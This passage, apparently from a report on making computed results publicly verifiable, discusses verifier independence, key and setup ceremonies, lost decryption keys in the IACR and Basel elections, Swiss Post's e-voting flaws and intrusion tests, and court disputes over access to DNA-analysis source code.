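Suppose that every verifier accepts all genuine proofs, and has a one-in-ten chance of accepting a false one because of a fault in its program. X's acceptance then multiplies the odds that a proof is genuine by 1/0.1 = 10. If ten verifiers each wrote their own program and the programs' faults are unrelated, their acceptances together multiply the odds by 10^10. But if Y downloaded the same program as X, Y will accept any false proof that X accepted, so Y's acceptance leaves the odds unchanged. Ten verifiers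 running the same program therefore multiply the odds by only 10, the same as one verifier.

Most real verifiers are only partly independent. Suppose ten teams write their own programs but all use the same software library for one step, and there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that a fault in the library lets a false proof through. All ten then accept a false proof with probability at least 0.01, so their agreement cannot multiply the odds that the proof is correct by more than 100. Adding ninety more teams that use the library would not raise that limit, so the regulator would do better to pay one team to replace the library.

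Separate programs also cannot protect against faults in what they all check. Zcash's Orchard circuit lacked a constraint, so every correct program would have accepted counterfeit proofs because they satisfied the circuit's rules. Most of the faults that Chaliasos and colleagues collected were in circuits, so this is the more common danger. To be independent in this respect, verifiers need to inspect the circuit separately, or write a second one from the plain-language rule and compare the results. Because that is expensive, a regulator might reasonably have only two teams do it while more teams run the daily checks.

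Shared habits of thought are harder to see than shared code. Goldman notes that two experts who have never influenced each other may both have learned from the same third person. Cryptography is a small field, so verifiers from rival organisations may well have had the same teachers. A newer risk is that all ten teams ask the same AI model to review their code and all miss the faults it tends to overlook. The regulator should ask verifiers to disclose their libraries and AI tools along with their funding, since a layperson can understand a list showing that seven out of ten used the same library or tool.

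Verifiers can still draw on what others have done. Goldman allows that Y's agreement with X carries weight even if Y started from X's reasoning, as long as Y looked for flaws and would have dissented after finding one. A team that reads another's code line by line and tries to break it can therefore be a better check than a team that carelessly writes a new program.

### What experts and voters say about trust

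Survey experiments on election audits suggest that people pay attention to who does the checking. In *Trust in the Count* (2024), Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues had Americans evaluate descriptions of audits that differed in several ways. Features such as who conducted the audit affected their evaluations more than the discrepancy it found. This is worrying because the discrepancy bears more directly on whether the right candidate won, but it is also roughly what Goldman would recommend, since most people can judge an auditor's independence better than an error rate. The audits were imaginary, and people may react differently when their own candidate has just lost.

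Between March and June 2024, Haney and colleagues interviewed 33 election experts about end-to-end verifiable voting, all of whom might influence whether the United States adopts it. Nine worked in cybersecurity, nine in general election work, eight in accessibility and seven in usability. Those who reported their experience had worked on elections for an average of 23.5 years.

The experts disagreed about whether such systems would raise voters' confidence. Supporters liked giving people direct evidence instead of asking them to trust officials, and some also liked that voters could consult whichever outside checker they trusted most. Sceptics doubted that voters would understand the evidence or care about it. "You can't create voter confidence with math," one cybersecurity expert told the interviewers. Six of the nine cybersecurity experts had doubts about how well the technology would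 work in practice, and the usability experts were mostly negative.

Some doubts were about false alarms. One expert feared that a verifier who found a small error would make the whole election look compromised, even if the procedures were basically sound. Another imagined many voters misremembering their choices and reporting that the system had changed them. Several wanted paper ballots to settle such disputes. A supporter of the technology answered that voters are better off knowing about a problem even if they cannot prove it to others. That is right in principle, but it makes the response to an alarm even more important.

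Even these experts had trouble describing the system. Twenty-two gave a reasonable account that covered at least one of its three checks, five mixed correct and incorrect statements, and three did not try. Four wrongly thought it would let someone trace a person's vote, much like the London voters who thought their receipts revealed their votes. An election official who believed this would pass the mistake on to voters, so training the people the public asks for help may matter as much as recruiting famous verifiers.

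The interviews record what experts expect of voters, which could be wrong. Haney and colleagues interviewed no serving election officials, and the 2024 election may have changed some minds. The little direct evidence from American voters is more encouraging. In exit interviews at the four small elections that used end-to-end verification, voters reported few difficulties, and many said that it increased their confidence. Those places had prepared carefully, with public meetings or practice voting, and some voters said they already trusted their local officials. Nobody knows whether the same approach would persuade a suspicious electorate.

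A perfect proof of the vote count would probably not answer the suspicions people actually have. One expert pointed out that most Americans already believe officials counted their own vote correctly, and that those with doubts tend to worry about ineligible people voting, which such a proof does not address. Verifiers of AI could have the same difficulty with a user who accepts that her answer came from the tested model but thinks the government should never have let the industry write the test.

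## Running key and setup ceremonies in public

Someone who doubts how a secret key was created cannot rerun the process, as they could rerun the check on a proof. If the testing laboratory in the running example secretly copied its signing key on the first day, its certificates would look no different. Organisations that want the public to accept such a key therefore sometimes create or use it in a ceremony, a scripted event with witnesses and a record for people who were not there.

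A ceremony should make it hard for any one person to copy the secret key or use it alone. It should also let witnesses confirm that the public key people later rely on is the one from the ceremony. A signing key has to last for years, so its keepers must guard against loss as well as theft. In a trusted setup, which some proof systems need, participants must destroy the secret at once, because anyone who kept it could forge proofs.

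### The internet's root key

The Domain Name System finds the numerical address behind a name such as example.org. Since 2010 a chain of digital signatures has let computers detect forged answers, and the chain ends in a single root key. Someone who stole that key and could also intercept people's traffic could send them to fake websites. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates domain names, keeps the key in tamper-resistant signing devices at two sites, in California and Virginia. About four times a year, it holds a ceremony at one of the sites to sign the working keys for the coming months.

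1. A ceremony administrator leads the group through a published script, and an internal witness records the time of each step and any departure from the script. At least three of the site's seven "crypto officers" normally attend. They are volunteers who work for neither ICANN nor Verisign, the company that maintains the root's data.
2. Two staff members each open one safe. The first safe holds the signing device, and the second holds locked boxes with the smartcards that activate it. Each officer has a key to her own box.
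3. The group compares the serial numbers on the sealed bags with those recorded last time.
4. The administrator starts a laptop from a disc, after the group has compared the disc's hash with the published one. The laptop has no hard drive on which to keep anything.
5. Three smartcards activate the device. The administrator loads Verisign's file of working keys and reads out its hash, a Verisign representative confirms it, and the device signs.
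6. Staff seal the equipment in new numbered bags and lock it away. ICANN broadcasts the ceremony and publishes the video, the annotated script and the logs.

The ceremony could go ahead even if four officers lost their cards, but a thief would need three cards and the device. Ceremonies have still been disrupted. In February 2020 a safe in California would not open, and ICANN postponed the ceremony for a few days while a locksmith drilled through the lock. Two months later the pandemic kept the officers at home. Some of them sent ICANN the keys to their boxes and watched by video, and staff signed nine months of working keys in one session. This was a sensible response to an emergency, but it gave staff physical control of everything needed for the ceremony, with only remote observers to stop them.

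### Making a secret that nobody knows

A trusted setup produces a public value g^s such that nobody knows s. In the mathematical groups that cryptographers use, nobody knows a feasible way to work back from g^s to s. The first participant picks a secret number a and publishes g^a. The second picks b and raises the first result to that power, and the third does the same with c:

((g^a)^b)^c = g^(abc).

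If the three secrets were 3, 5 and 7, s would be 105. Someone who had learned the 3 and the 5 would still need the 7, and real secrets, at more than 70 digits, are too long to guess. Each participant also proves that she built on the previous value. Otherwise the last one could discard everyone else's work and publish g^s for an s she chose herself. Anyone can recheck these proofs later. Nobody can check whether the participants destroyed their secrets, but the setup is safe if at least one of them did.

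The company behind the cryptocurrency Zcash ran its first ceremony in October 2016 with six participants in different places. They used computers with no network connection, moved data on DVDs and then destroyed the computers. One of the participants was the company's chief executive. Another used a false name, and in 2022 Edward Snowden, who had leaked secret files from the US National Security Agency, revealed that it was him.

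A cheaper way of handling data on the Ethereum blockchain required a setup ceremony, which its organisers opened to anyone with a web browser and a suitable online account. They counted 141,416 contributions between January and August 2023. Participants took turns, and most needed only a few minutes of computing.

Suppose each participant has only a 10 per cent chance of being honest, which here includes having a secure computer and really deleting the secret. If the participants are independent, the probability that at least one is honest is

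1 − 0.9^6 ≈ 0.47

for six participants, and

1 − 0.9^100 ≈ 0.99997

for 100. Ten per cent is probably too harsh for six carefully chosen people. At 50 per cent each, the first figure rises to about 98 per cent. So the safety of a small ceremony depends heavily on what one thinks of the participants, while a large one is safe even on a gloomy view of them.

Ethereum's figure counts contributions, and one person may have made several. That matters less than it would in a vote, because extra contributions cannot weaken the setup. In an open ceremony, a citizen who distrusts everyone involved can take part, check that the public record includes her contribution, and delete her secret. If her own computer is secure, she no longer has to trust any other participant to have deleted theirs. She cannot prove to others that she deleted her secret, but they could have taken part too.

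As with verifiers that all use one library, these calculations fail if the participants share a weakness. Suppose their common software has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the secrets. With 44 or more participants, a leak is then more likely than having no honest participant, since 0.9^44 ≈ 0.0097. Participants in Ethereum's ceremony could choose from several independently written programs, but many probably just used the official web page.

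In 2018, Gabizon found a flaw that allowed counterfeiting in Zcash. The values behind the flaw were in the public record of Zcash's ceremony, so the company took the record down. Until it had fixed the flaw, it falsely told people who asked for the record that someone had deleted it by accident. Outsiders could not check the ceremony during those months.

### Trustees who do as they are told

Election authorities also divide secret keys among several people, called trustees, so that no single official can decrypt individual votes. In *REACTIVE*, Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira find that in practice trustees are often "reduced to automata" who press the buttons they are told to press.

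In Franklin County, Idaho, ordinary citizens served as trustees in 2022, using devices with the software already installed. Each device needed its trustee's fingerprint, but the election administrator stored the devices in safes, along with thumb drives that held copies of the keys. So the trustees added hardly any protection against the administrator, though nobody could expect elaborate security for a system that only 113 voters used.

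Swiss Post, which runs Switzerland's online voting system, has far more expertise. It holds four keys on machines with four different operating systems, so a flaw in one should not expose all four keys. Several expert teams operate the machines, but they all seem to answer to Swiss Post. The cantons hold more keys, which may add independence, depending on who supplies their equipment and software.

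The Belgian university UCLouvain came closer to the ideal in an election run with the Helios voting system. Trustees from different groups of voters met in person and made the keys on laptops without hard drives or network connections. Outside experts supervised, and the program was short enough for them to read on the spot. Afterwards each trustee compared the published key with her own copy.

That program could be short because the election used a simple scheme that needs every trustee's key. Benaloh and colleagues estimate the scheme takes about a dozen lines of code. Schemes that tolerate a missing trustee need several rounds of secret messages, and even an expert may be uncomfortable reviewing their code during a ceremony.

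The extra complexity can hide mistakes in the mathematics too. Suppose three trustees publish the values K₁, K₂ and K₃, and multiply them to get the election's public key. The third trustee waits for the others, picks a secret s, and publishes

K₃ = g^s / (K₁K₂).

The product is then g^s, and she can decrypt every vote alone. The usual defence is to make each trustee prove that she knows the secret behind her own value, or commit to the value before seeing the others. A scheme published in 2013 with a security proof had neither defence. Benaloh and colleagues show that two dishonest trustees out of three could carry out a version of this attack on it, and that the public record would look normal. The developers of the voting system Belenios cite that scheme as the basis of their own, but they had added a different check, which Benaloh and colleagues prove is sufficient.

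One proposal is to replace human trustees with protected hardware that attests to every decryption and to the final deletion of the keys. Auditors could then check whether anyone had decrypted more than the totals, whereas human trustees cannot prove that they haven't. An AI regulator that did this would again depend on chip makers, though spreading the keys over hardware from different makers would reduce that dependence.

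### When the key is gone

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) also uses Helios for its elections. In November 2025 it had to abandon one after a month of voting because it could not decrypt the result. Its rules divided the key among three trustees and required all three shares for decryption, so that no two trustees could collude. One trustee had "irretrievably lost" his private key through an honest mistake, according to the announcement reproduced in *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025).

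The association started a new election at once. heise online's *WTF* reports that the association also lowered the requirement to two keys out of three and promised a set procedure for looking after them, and that the trustee who had lost his key resigned. In the comments on Schneier's (2025) *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, one reader asked whether two trustees could now collude, which they could. Another proposed five trustees, any three of whom could decrypt the result.

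Suppose each trustee independently has a 1 per cent chance of losing a share. If all three shares are necessary, the election fails with probability

1 − 0.99^3 ≈ 0.03.

If two are enough, it fails only when at least two trustees lose theirs:

3 × 0.01^2 × 0.99 + 0.01^3 ≈ 0.0003.

The same kind of calculation gives the risk of collusion. The last column of the table is based on an illustrative 10 per cent chance that each trustee is corrupt.

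| Shares needed | Chance of losing the key | Chance of enough corrupt trustees |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.9% |

The IACR's change makes loss about 100 times less likely and collusion 28 times more likely. A three-of-five threshold makes both less likely than two-of-three does, but it requires finding two more reliable people.

Organisers will tend to worry more about lost keys than about trustees secretly reading votes, because everyone notices a lost key, while secret reading may never be detected. Benaloh and colleagues point out that the public will probably blame the organiser for a lost key rather than a volunteer. This gives the organiser a strong incentive to keep copies of all the keys, even if it has no wish to read votes. An organiser with all the keys can read votes alone, so the true threshold is one regardless of the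 rules.

The right threshold also depends on how much harm losing the key would do. If a laboratory loses the key it uses to sign safety certificates, it can create another and sign them again, so it can risk requiring more shares. Requiring more shares is more dangerous in an election, where losing the decryption key may leave people's votes uncounted.

### Basel's unopened ballot box

In the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt, officials could not open the electronic ballot box after the national votes of 8 March 2026. The box held 2,048 votes, mostly from Swiss citizens living abroad. A government spokesperson told Swissinfo (*E-voting debacle in Basel*, 2026) that staff had tried three USB sticks with the correct code and none worked, although the same people had used the procedure successfully countless times.

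If each stick had an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, all three would fail together once in a million attempts. A common cause is much more likely, though it is not certain how many sticks failed. A member of the cantonal parliament, the Grosser Rat Basel-Stadt, pointed out conflicting accounts of whether the problem affected one stick or several, and asked whether there was a backup. Under the canton's published rules, in Staatskanzlei Basel-Stadt's *E-Voting Basel-Stadt* (2025), the head of electronic voting is responsible for installing the software, storing the hardware and securely deleting the data. When one office prepares and stores all the sticks in the same way, a single fault can easily affect the spares too.

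Bluewin's *Electronic votes probably cannot be counted in the canton of Basel-Stadt* reports that, two days before the vote, Basel-Stadt saw no sign of outside manipulation. The canton later ordered an external investigation, and the public prosecutor opened a criminal one. Swissinfo's *Basel e-voting glitch leaves 2,000 votes uncounted* reports that police specialists had found indications of possible electoral fraud, enough for an "initial suspicion", which justifies an investigation but does not establish that anyone committed fraud. The canton suspended its online voting trial until the end of 2026.

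Officials stressed that the fault lay in Basel's access to the votes, not in Swiss Post's voting system. The political scientist Michael Hermann replied that any human error is also related to the system. He is right about what voters are owed, because a mathematically sound ballot box doesn't help them if nobody can open it. The missing votes did not change the results, but the Federal Chancellery agreed that the affected voters' political rights were being violated. One voter asked for another way to vote as soon as she heard about the problem, but it was too late.

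Rehearsals could prevent some of these failures. Before voting opens, officials can encrypt a dummy ballot and have the trustees decrypt it with the shares they will use later. They can repeat the test while there is still time to send out paper ballots. Each rehearsal gives a thief another chance to steal a share, but with one, the IACR might have discovered its missing key before its members spent a month voting. A rehearsal would also make sabotage harder to hide, because investigators would know when the key last worked.

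### Evidence or ritual

The accounting scholar Michael Power made the best-known case for doubting such procedures in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). He examined the spread of auditing through British public life and argued that auditors often check an organisation's systems of control instead of the work itself. Such audits can reassure people without giving them much reason to be reassured. A key ceremony is open to the same criticism. Viewers can watch staff read serial numbers from plastic bags, but they can't see whether anyone has a copy of the key, which is what they want to know.

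The criticism fits some steps better than others, depending on whether the record would reveal cheating. If an insider swapped Verisign's file, the hash read aloud would not match. If a participant in a trusted setup ignored the earlier contributions, anyone who checked the record would find out. The records of these steps are therefore evidence that nobody cheated in these ways. But a film of someone destroying a computer looks the same whether or not she copied the secret first. Destroying the computer is still sensible, because it removes traces she may have forgotten, but the film should hardly change a sceptic's mind.

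Even the theatrical parts of a ceremony have some practical value. A script lets viewers who know no cryptography notice a skipped step, and an insider who wants to cheat has to do it in front of colleagues and cameras. These safeguards work only if the witnesses are willing to interrupt. Trustees who do not understand their task may say nothing while an administrator decrypts too much, and their presence will make the result look more trustworthy than it is.

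An onlooker at a well-run ceremony learns who was there, what they visibly did, whether any of them objected, and whether the ceremony's public results match the ones in use. She cannot tell what happened inside the signing device, or whether its maker or an earlier keeper had already compromised it. Watching a testing laboratory create its signing key would give her some reason to think its certificates are hard to forge.

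Power's criticism is therefore a good reason to change who takes part. The laboratory could give shares of its signing key to a consumer group, a rival developer and a foreign regulator, among others, and let each bring a device it had bought itself and a program of its choice. The ceremony would take longer, and something would probably go wrong on camera. But a participant with her own equipment and a reason to distrust the laboratory can refuse to continue, and the laboratory could not proceed without her if the rules required her share.

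## Publishing the code and inviting attack: Swiss online voting

Only a few skeptics can take part in a key ceremony. In 2019 Switzerland invited anyone in the world to look for faults in a new online voting system by reading its code or attacking a copy of it. The attackers found almost nothing, but researchers who read the code found that an insider could change votes and still produce a proof of a correct count that would pass verification.

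Swiss cantons began online voting trials in 2004. By 2019, four cantons used a system from Swiss Post, the state-owned postal company, with software by the Spanish firm Scytl. Each voter received a sheet of secret codes by post. After voting, she compared the codes on her screen with the sheet to confirm that the server had recorded her choices. Federal rules capped the share of voters who could use this version. To offer online voting to everyone, a canton needed a system in which auditors could also check the count, which Swiss law calls complete verifiability.

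An accredited body had to certify such a system, and its source code had to be public. Anyone could "examine, modify, compile and execute" the code and publish studies of it. Driza Maurer (2018), in *E-voting source code publication*, describes this as turning "security by transparency" from a good practice into a legal duty. The national government and the cantons had also agreed in 2017 to hold a public intrusion test, in which volunteers try to break into a copy of the system.

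Certification already included an intrusion test by professionals. The public test would bring in many more people, according to *Public intrusion test Swiss Post system 2019* by the Federal Chancellery, which authorises online voting. The Chancellery's final report, *Vote électronique* (2019), adds that officials wanted more independent specialists to understand the system, so that the country would not depend on a few people or organisations.

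### What the attackers found

The test ran from 25 February to 24 March 2019. The final report lists 3,186 registrations from 137 countries, but only 1,090 people or teams logged in, and 80 people submitted a total of 173 reports. SCRT, the security firm that assessed the reports for the authorities, confirmed 16 as minor departures from good practice. Swiss Post paid 2,000 francs in rewards from a fund of 150,000. Nobody broke in, altered a vote or found out how anyone had voted.

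Swiss Post's *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019) describes "around 3,200 international IT experts" attacking the system. That overstates the test, since most people who registered never logged in, and the Chancellery thought some participants were probably just interested citizens. The rules also banned attacks on the cantons, the printers of the code sheets and voters' own computers, and attempts to trick people with fake messages. The Chancellery replied to critics that a test cannot realistically simulate human mistakes and that officials had better ways to control those risks. That is a fair reason to leave those risks out, but the test therefore provides no evidence about them.

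In the same period, people reading the code sent Swiss Post 84 reports. It accepted 28 of them and rated three as critical.

### A commitment that someone could reopen

Before anyone decrypts the votes, four servers take turns shuffling them and re-encrypting them to look different, so that nobody can connect a vote with a voter. A dishonest server could replace some votes during this step, so each server must give a zero-knowledge proof that the votes it passed on are the votes it received. In that proof, the server first commits to its new order and then answers a challenge that depends on the commitment. If it could change what it had committed to after seeing the challenge, it could choose answers that made a false shuffle look valid.

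The system used a commitment based on powers instead of a hash. To commit to a number m, the server picks a random number r and publishes

C = g^m · h^r,

where g and h are public and the result is the remainder after division by a prime. To open the commitment, it reveals m and r. For example, let the prime be 23, with g = 2 and h = 8. A commitment to m = 4 with r = 5 is

2^4 · 8^5 = 524,288, which leaves remainder 3.

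A server that knows how h was made from g can cheat. Here 8 = 2^3, so C is really 2^(m + 3r), and raising m by 3 while lowering r by 1 changes nothing:

2^7 · 8^4 = 524,288, which again leaves remainder 3.

The server can therefore commit to 4 and later claim that it committed to 7. The secret exponent 3 makes this possible, and cryptographers call such a value a trapdoor. Anyone can find it by trial when the numbers are this small. The real system used a prime of more than 600 digits, and nobody knows a feasible way to find the exponent at that size. But whoever creates h by choosing an exponent already knows the trapdoor.

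In Swiss Post's code, each shuffling server created its values by raising g to random exponents. The security of the proof depended on the program deleting those exponents afterwards, and auditors could not check that it did. In *Ceci n'est pas une preuve*, Lewis, Pereira and Teague described two ways to use a kept exponent to alter votes and still pass verification. In the first, the server also had to learn the random numbers that voters' devices had used for encryption, perhaps through malware. The second did not require those numbers, but it required rigged election parameters and limited which candidates could gain or lose votes. Swiss Post and Scytl confirmed the analysis.

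The remedy is to compute h by hashing a public text, such as the name of the election. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and nobody learns an exponent. The same precaution would matter in the running example if the developer used this kind of commitment for its weights. If it chose h itself, it could commit to the tested model and later open that commitment as a cheaper model.

### Why certification missed it

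The code that Swiss Post published was already certified, and Scytl had written a formal proof of the system's security. Haines, Lewis and colleagues, in *How not to prove your election outcome*, saw no reason to think that this proof contained an error. But the security proof assumed that the shuffle proof was sound. The published theorem behind the shuffle proof assumed that nobody knew the exponents, and the code violated that assumption.

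The software contained a correct routine for generating the values but did not use it. As far as Haines and colleagues knew, none of the official audits had noticed the flaw. The specification also described the insecure method, so an auditor who compared the code with the specification would have found that they agreed.

Oversight of the supplier had also failed. According to Swiss Post's *Error in the source code discovered and rectified*, the error was identified in 2017, but Scytl did not fully correct it. Swiss Post added that an attacker would have needed control of its secured computers and help from several insiders. Even if so, complete verifiability was supposed to protect the count with only one honest server. If the proof is reliable only when the insiders are honest, the public still largely has to take their word for the result.

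The researchers then found a related weakness in the system cantons had used since 2016. Its proofs used the Fiat–Shamir method, in which a hash replaces the checker's coin toss. The hash has to cover the whole statement being proved. Scytl's software left out part of the statement, so a cheat could prepare a proof first and then choose a false statement to match. Malware on a voter's computer could have sent a meaningless vote while the voter still received all the right codes. Swiss Post ruled out past manipulation on the grounds that such votes would have shown up as invalid during decryption.

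Swiss Post withdrew the system from the national vote of 19 May 2019. In July it abandoned the system, so it had none to offer for the October parliamentary elections, as Swissinfo's *Swiss Post rolls out more secure version of e-voting platform* reports. The government also shelved its plan to make online voting a regular way to vote. The Australian state of New South Wales was using other Scytl software in an election at the time, and that software shared some of the flaws. Its code was not open to public review, so the flaws would probably have gone unnoticed there if Switzerland had not published its own code.

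### The rules since 2022

The Federal Chancellery's *Partial revision of the Ordinance on Political Rights* (2022) concludes that the old examinations had "not been effective", because publishing the code revealed serious flaws that certification had missed. New rules took effect in July 2022.

| | 2019 | Since July 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Who orders most examinations | The cantons or the system's operator | The Federal Chancellery |
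| Access to the code | Registration and restrictive terms | Free, without registration |
| Rewards for finding faults | One four-week test | A permanent programme and repeated tests |
| Most voters who may use a completely verifiable system | All | 30% of a canton's and 10% of the country's |

The limits in the last row do not count Swiss citizens abroad or people whose disability prevents them from voting secretly without help.

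The change in access terms may matter most. In 2019 Swiss Post made readers of the code agree not to publish a vulnerability until 45 days after they last communicated with the code's owners about it, so each new message might have restarted the 45 days. Critics objected that the law gave everyone a right to publish, and the Chancellery asked Swiss Post to revise its terms. Haines and colleagues had avoided the terms by using copies of the code that were circulating online, and then agreed a timetable for publication with the authorities. Under the current rules, the owner may still ask people to report a fault and wait before publishing it, but can penalise them only for using the code commercially or in a real vote.

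Article 11 of the ordinance also requires cantons to publish evidence that the programs in use were built from the published code (Federal Chancellery, 2022). Without this evidence, outsiders might spend months examining a program that isn't used in the vote. The AI developer has to prove the same sort of match.

The authorities now also pay experts to review the system regularly. The Federal Chancellery's *Examination of systems* lists reports on the cryptography, software and operations, the latest from May 2026. Several come from a group in Bern that includes Rolf Haenni, a good choice of examiner because he had independently pointed out the shuffle flaw in 2019.

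The new proofs are sound only if at least one of four control components works honestly, which publishing the code does not establish. The Chancellery accepts that the proofs mean little to a voter who doubts that any of the components does. The teams that run them all seem to answer to Swiss Post, so reading the code will not reassure someone who distrusts the company.

### What the yearly tests show

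Swiss Post has run a permanent reward programme since 2021 and an intrusion test every summer since 2022. Dauner's *Hacker test passed* (2026) reports the latest results for the company, and Netzwoche's *Ethische Hacker finden 6 Bugs im E-Voting-System der Post* (2026) compares them with those from the year before.

| Test | Participation | Reports | Confirmed | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3,186 registrations | 173 | 16 | 2,000 francs |
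| 2025 | 2,600 internet addresses | – | 1 | 500 francs |
| 2026 | 5,479 internet addresses | 85 | 6 | About 38,000 francs |

Swiss Post rated one of the 2026 findings high in severity because it could have disrupted the voting server, though it could not have changed any votes. Swiss Post rated none critical, and Dauner writes that the digital ballot box withstood the attacks.

How much should that reassure a voter? Suppose she thinks that a serious hidden flaw is as likely as not. If the test had an 80 per cent chance of finding such a flaw, a clean result lowers her estimate to

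(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17 per cent.

If the test had only a 2 per cent chance of finding a flaw, her estimate barely moves, from 50 to 49.5 per cent. The number of attackers does not show which figure is closer to the truth. In 2019 the chance of finding the shuffle flaw by attacking the website was practically zero, because exploiting it required control of a shuffling server, and ten times as many participants would have missed it too. Internet addresses are also a poor measure of effort, since one person can use several and a curious visitor counts as much as an expert. A break-in test was also unlikely to reveal the fault that left Basel's electronic votes uncounted in March 2026.

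Skill and access matter more. In March 2026 the security firm Orange Cyberdefense examined the system for the Chancellery with full access to the code. Its *E-voting 1.5.3.2 Security Audit Report* (2026) says that 15 days of work revealed no problem in the voting website and one low-risk flaw in a tool for election staff. The testers noticed the flaw while installing the system on their own computers, and someone attacking only the public website would have had little chance of seeing it.

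Swiss Post seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. In 2026 it gave 20 selected testers a version with weaker defences so that they could examine what lay behind them. Confirmed findings rose that year, but so did participation, and Dauner does not say how many of the six findings came from the selected group. It would help if Swiss Post published what each group could access, how long its members worked and which findings were theirs.

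Swiss Post's top reward for finding a flaw is 230,000 euros, and the most it has paid so far is 40,000, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *Post startet neue Runde für Intrusion Tests am E-Voting-System*. The unclaimed top prize suggests that the system is hard to break, provided that capable people tried and expected to be paid. That decision rests with Swiss Post. Inside IT's *Hacker finden keine Lücke im E-Voting der Post* (2026) reports that Swiss Post's own staff judged the 85 submissions, whereas an outside firm did the judging in 2019. The rules require each submission to be published with its assessment, which makes an unfair rejection easier to expose. However, a government that wanted to change a Swiss vote could offer the finder of a flaw more than 230,000 euros.

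### Why the right to publish mattered

Officials and critics drew different lessons from the 2019 test. The Chancellery called it a real success because competent people had taken part and gained experience with the system. It conceded that the most useful reports concerned flaws in the code, but thought publicity for the test had probably encouraged more people to read the code. Swiss Post said the test's whole purpose was to find errors.

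Haines and colleagues were less reassured. They were a small team, new to the code, and had inspected only a fraction of it, so they saw no reason to think that fixing the known flaws would make the system secure. They also thought Switzerland's problems should raise doubts about other countries' systems, particularly those that had never been open to long public scrutiny. Otherwise, a country that publishes its code would look worse than one that hides the same flaws.

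The critics explain better what worked. Swiss Post first responded to the shuffle flaw by scheduling the correction for its next regular release. It suspended the system a few weeks later, after the researchers had reported another flaw and both were public. If the researchers had been free to read the code but not to publish their findings, Swiss Post and the authorities would have decided alone how serious the problem was. Some of those officials had relied on the failed certification and had reasons to play the problem down.

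Publishing the code still falls short of the German standard that citizens should be able to check an election without expert knowledge. Few Swiss voters could have found the flaw or followed the technical argument about it, but they could understand that independent researchers had shown how to fake a proof and that Swiss Post had admitted it. Disclosure led to this public dispute only because skilled people chose to read the code. If a regulator publishes code and receives no reports of flaws, it should therefore find out whether anyone has examined it.

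### Swisscom and Geneva

In November 2026 a journalist revealed that Swiss Post would hand part of the system's operation to Swisscom, the state-controlled telephone company, from the start of 2028. *Die Post lagert Teile von eVoting an Swisscom aus* (Fichter, 2026) reports that the tender did not seem to have been public. Swiss Post told Inside IT that it had invited several suppliers to bid and judged them by uniform criteria (*E-Voting*, 2026). Swisscom will process public data, such as the questions and candidates, while the parts that protect secrecy and verifiability stay in Swiss Post's data centre. Some people involved told Fichter that the outsourcing goes further, which Swiss Post denies. The published code cannot settle this dispute because it does not show who runs the machines.

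Geneva gave up its own online voting system in 2019 and now wants to use Swiss Post's. Netzwoche's *Genf steht vor E-Voting-Comeback* (2026) reports that the canton's parliament voted 78 to 8 in October 2026 for the required change in the law, and that the canton hopes to start with the vote of 6 June 2027 if the federal government grants a licence. A parliamentary committee argued that Geneva would no longer have to bear the costs and risks of development alone. The canton will also benefit from others examining the code. But no other system is now available to Swiss cantons, so the next serious flaw could force every canton that votes online to stop at the same time.

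## Giving affected people a way to challenge the result in court

Volunteer researchers found the flaw in Switzerland's voting code, and nobody was required to look for it. A defendant who may go to prison because of a computed result cannot wait for volunteers, and she has a stronger claim to inspect the program than the public does. She needs to know whether the result in her case is right, and a low average error rate does not establish that. She may also know something the programmers never considered, for instance that her brothers slept in the same room. Showing the program to her expert under a court order exposes much less than publishing it. And since the state has to prove its case against her, she should not lose because she was unable to examine the evidence. She has to persuade a judge about her own case, whereas contestability in elections requires evidence that can persuade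 the public.

American courts have argued about this mostly over DNA-mixture software. If several people have touched a gun, a swab from it contains a mixture of their DNA, often with parts missing. The software estimates how likely the laboratory's data would be if the defendant had contributed, and divides that by how likely they would be if an unrelated person had contributed instead:

likelihood ratio = P(data | defendant contributed) / P(data | unrelated person contributed).

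The ratio multiplies the odds set by the other evidence, so it is not itself the probability of guilt. Suppose the other evidence narrows the men who could have left the DNA to a million. The odds that the defendant left it are then about one to a million. A ratio of 10,000 raises those odds only to about one to 100, while a ratio of a quintillion (10^18) leaves practically no doubt. Two laboratories reported figures of roughly these two sizes for Martell Chubbs.

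### How American courts have divided

In 2012 California prosecutors charged Chubbs with a murder from 1977. One laboratory found that his DNA matched the main male profile from the victim, a profile that about one in 10,000 African Americans would match. Cybergenetics, a private company, then analysed the data with its program TrueAllele and reported a match 1.62 quintillion times more probable than coincidence. The trial judge ordered the company to produce the program's source code, and excluded the result when prosecutors refused to hand over the code.

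In *The People v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2015), the California Court of Appeal overturned the disclosure order. It held that a defendant must show specifically why a trade secret is relevant and necessary to the defence. Chubbs's expert had declared that he needed the code but had not explained how he would use it. The court added that the right to confront witnesses did not entitle Chubbs to privileged material before trial. He pleaded no contest in 2016, according to slides by Cybergenetics. Justia's *California v. Superior Court (Dominguez)* (2018) summarises a later ruling that denied another defendant the code of STRmix, a rival program.

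Courts can reasonably ask an expert what he would do with the code. But if they set the standard too high, a defendant would have to identify a fault in the program before seeing it.

New Jersey took the opposite view after a shooting in Jersey City that killed one person and wounded a ten-year-old girl. TrueAllele linked Corey Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask. Cybergenetics offered his expert a supervised look at the code, with handwritten notes only and an automatic penalty of $1 million for any breach. The company's co-founder, Mark Perlin, estimated that someone could read ten lines an hour. The program has 170,000 lines, so reading it would take

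170,000 / 10 = 17,000 hours,

or about eight and a half working years. The Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey, in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), cited this estimate as a reason why the offer was inadequate.

The court ordered access to the code, test records, bug reports and change logs under a protective order, which forbids the recipients from sharing what they see. Before ordering access, a judge must consider whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how the court can protect the company's property, and anything else particular to the case. The ruling left TrueAllele's reliability for the trial judge to decide after Pickett's expert had a chance to investigate.

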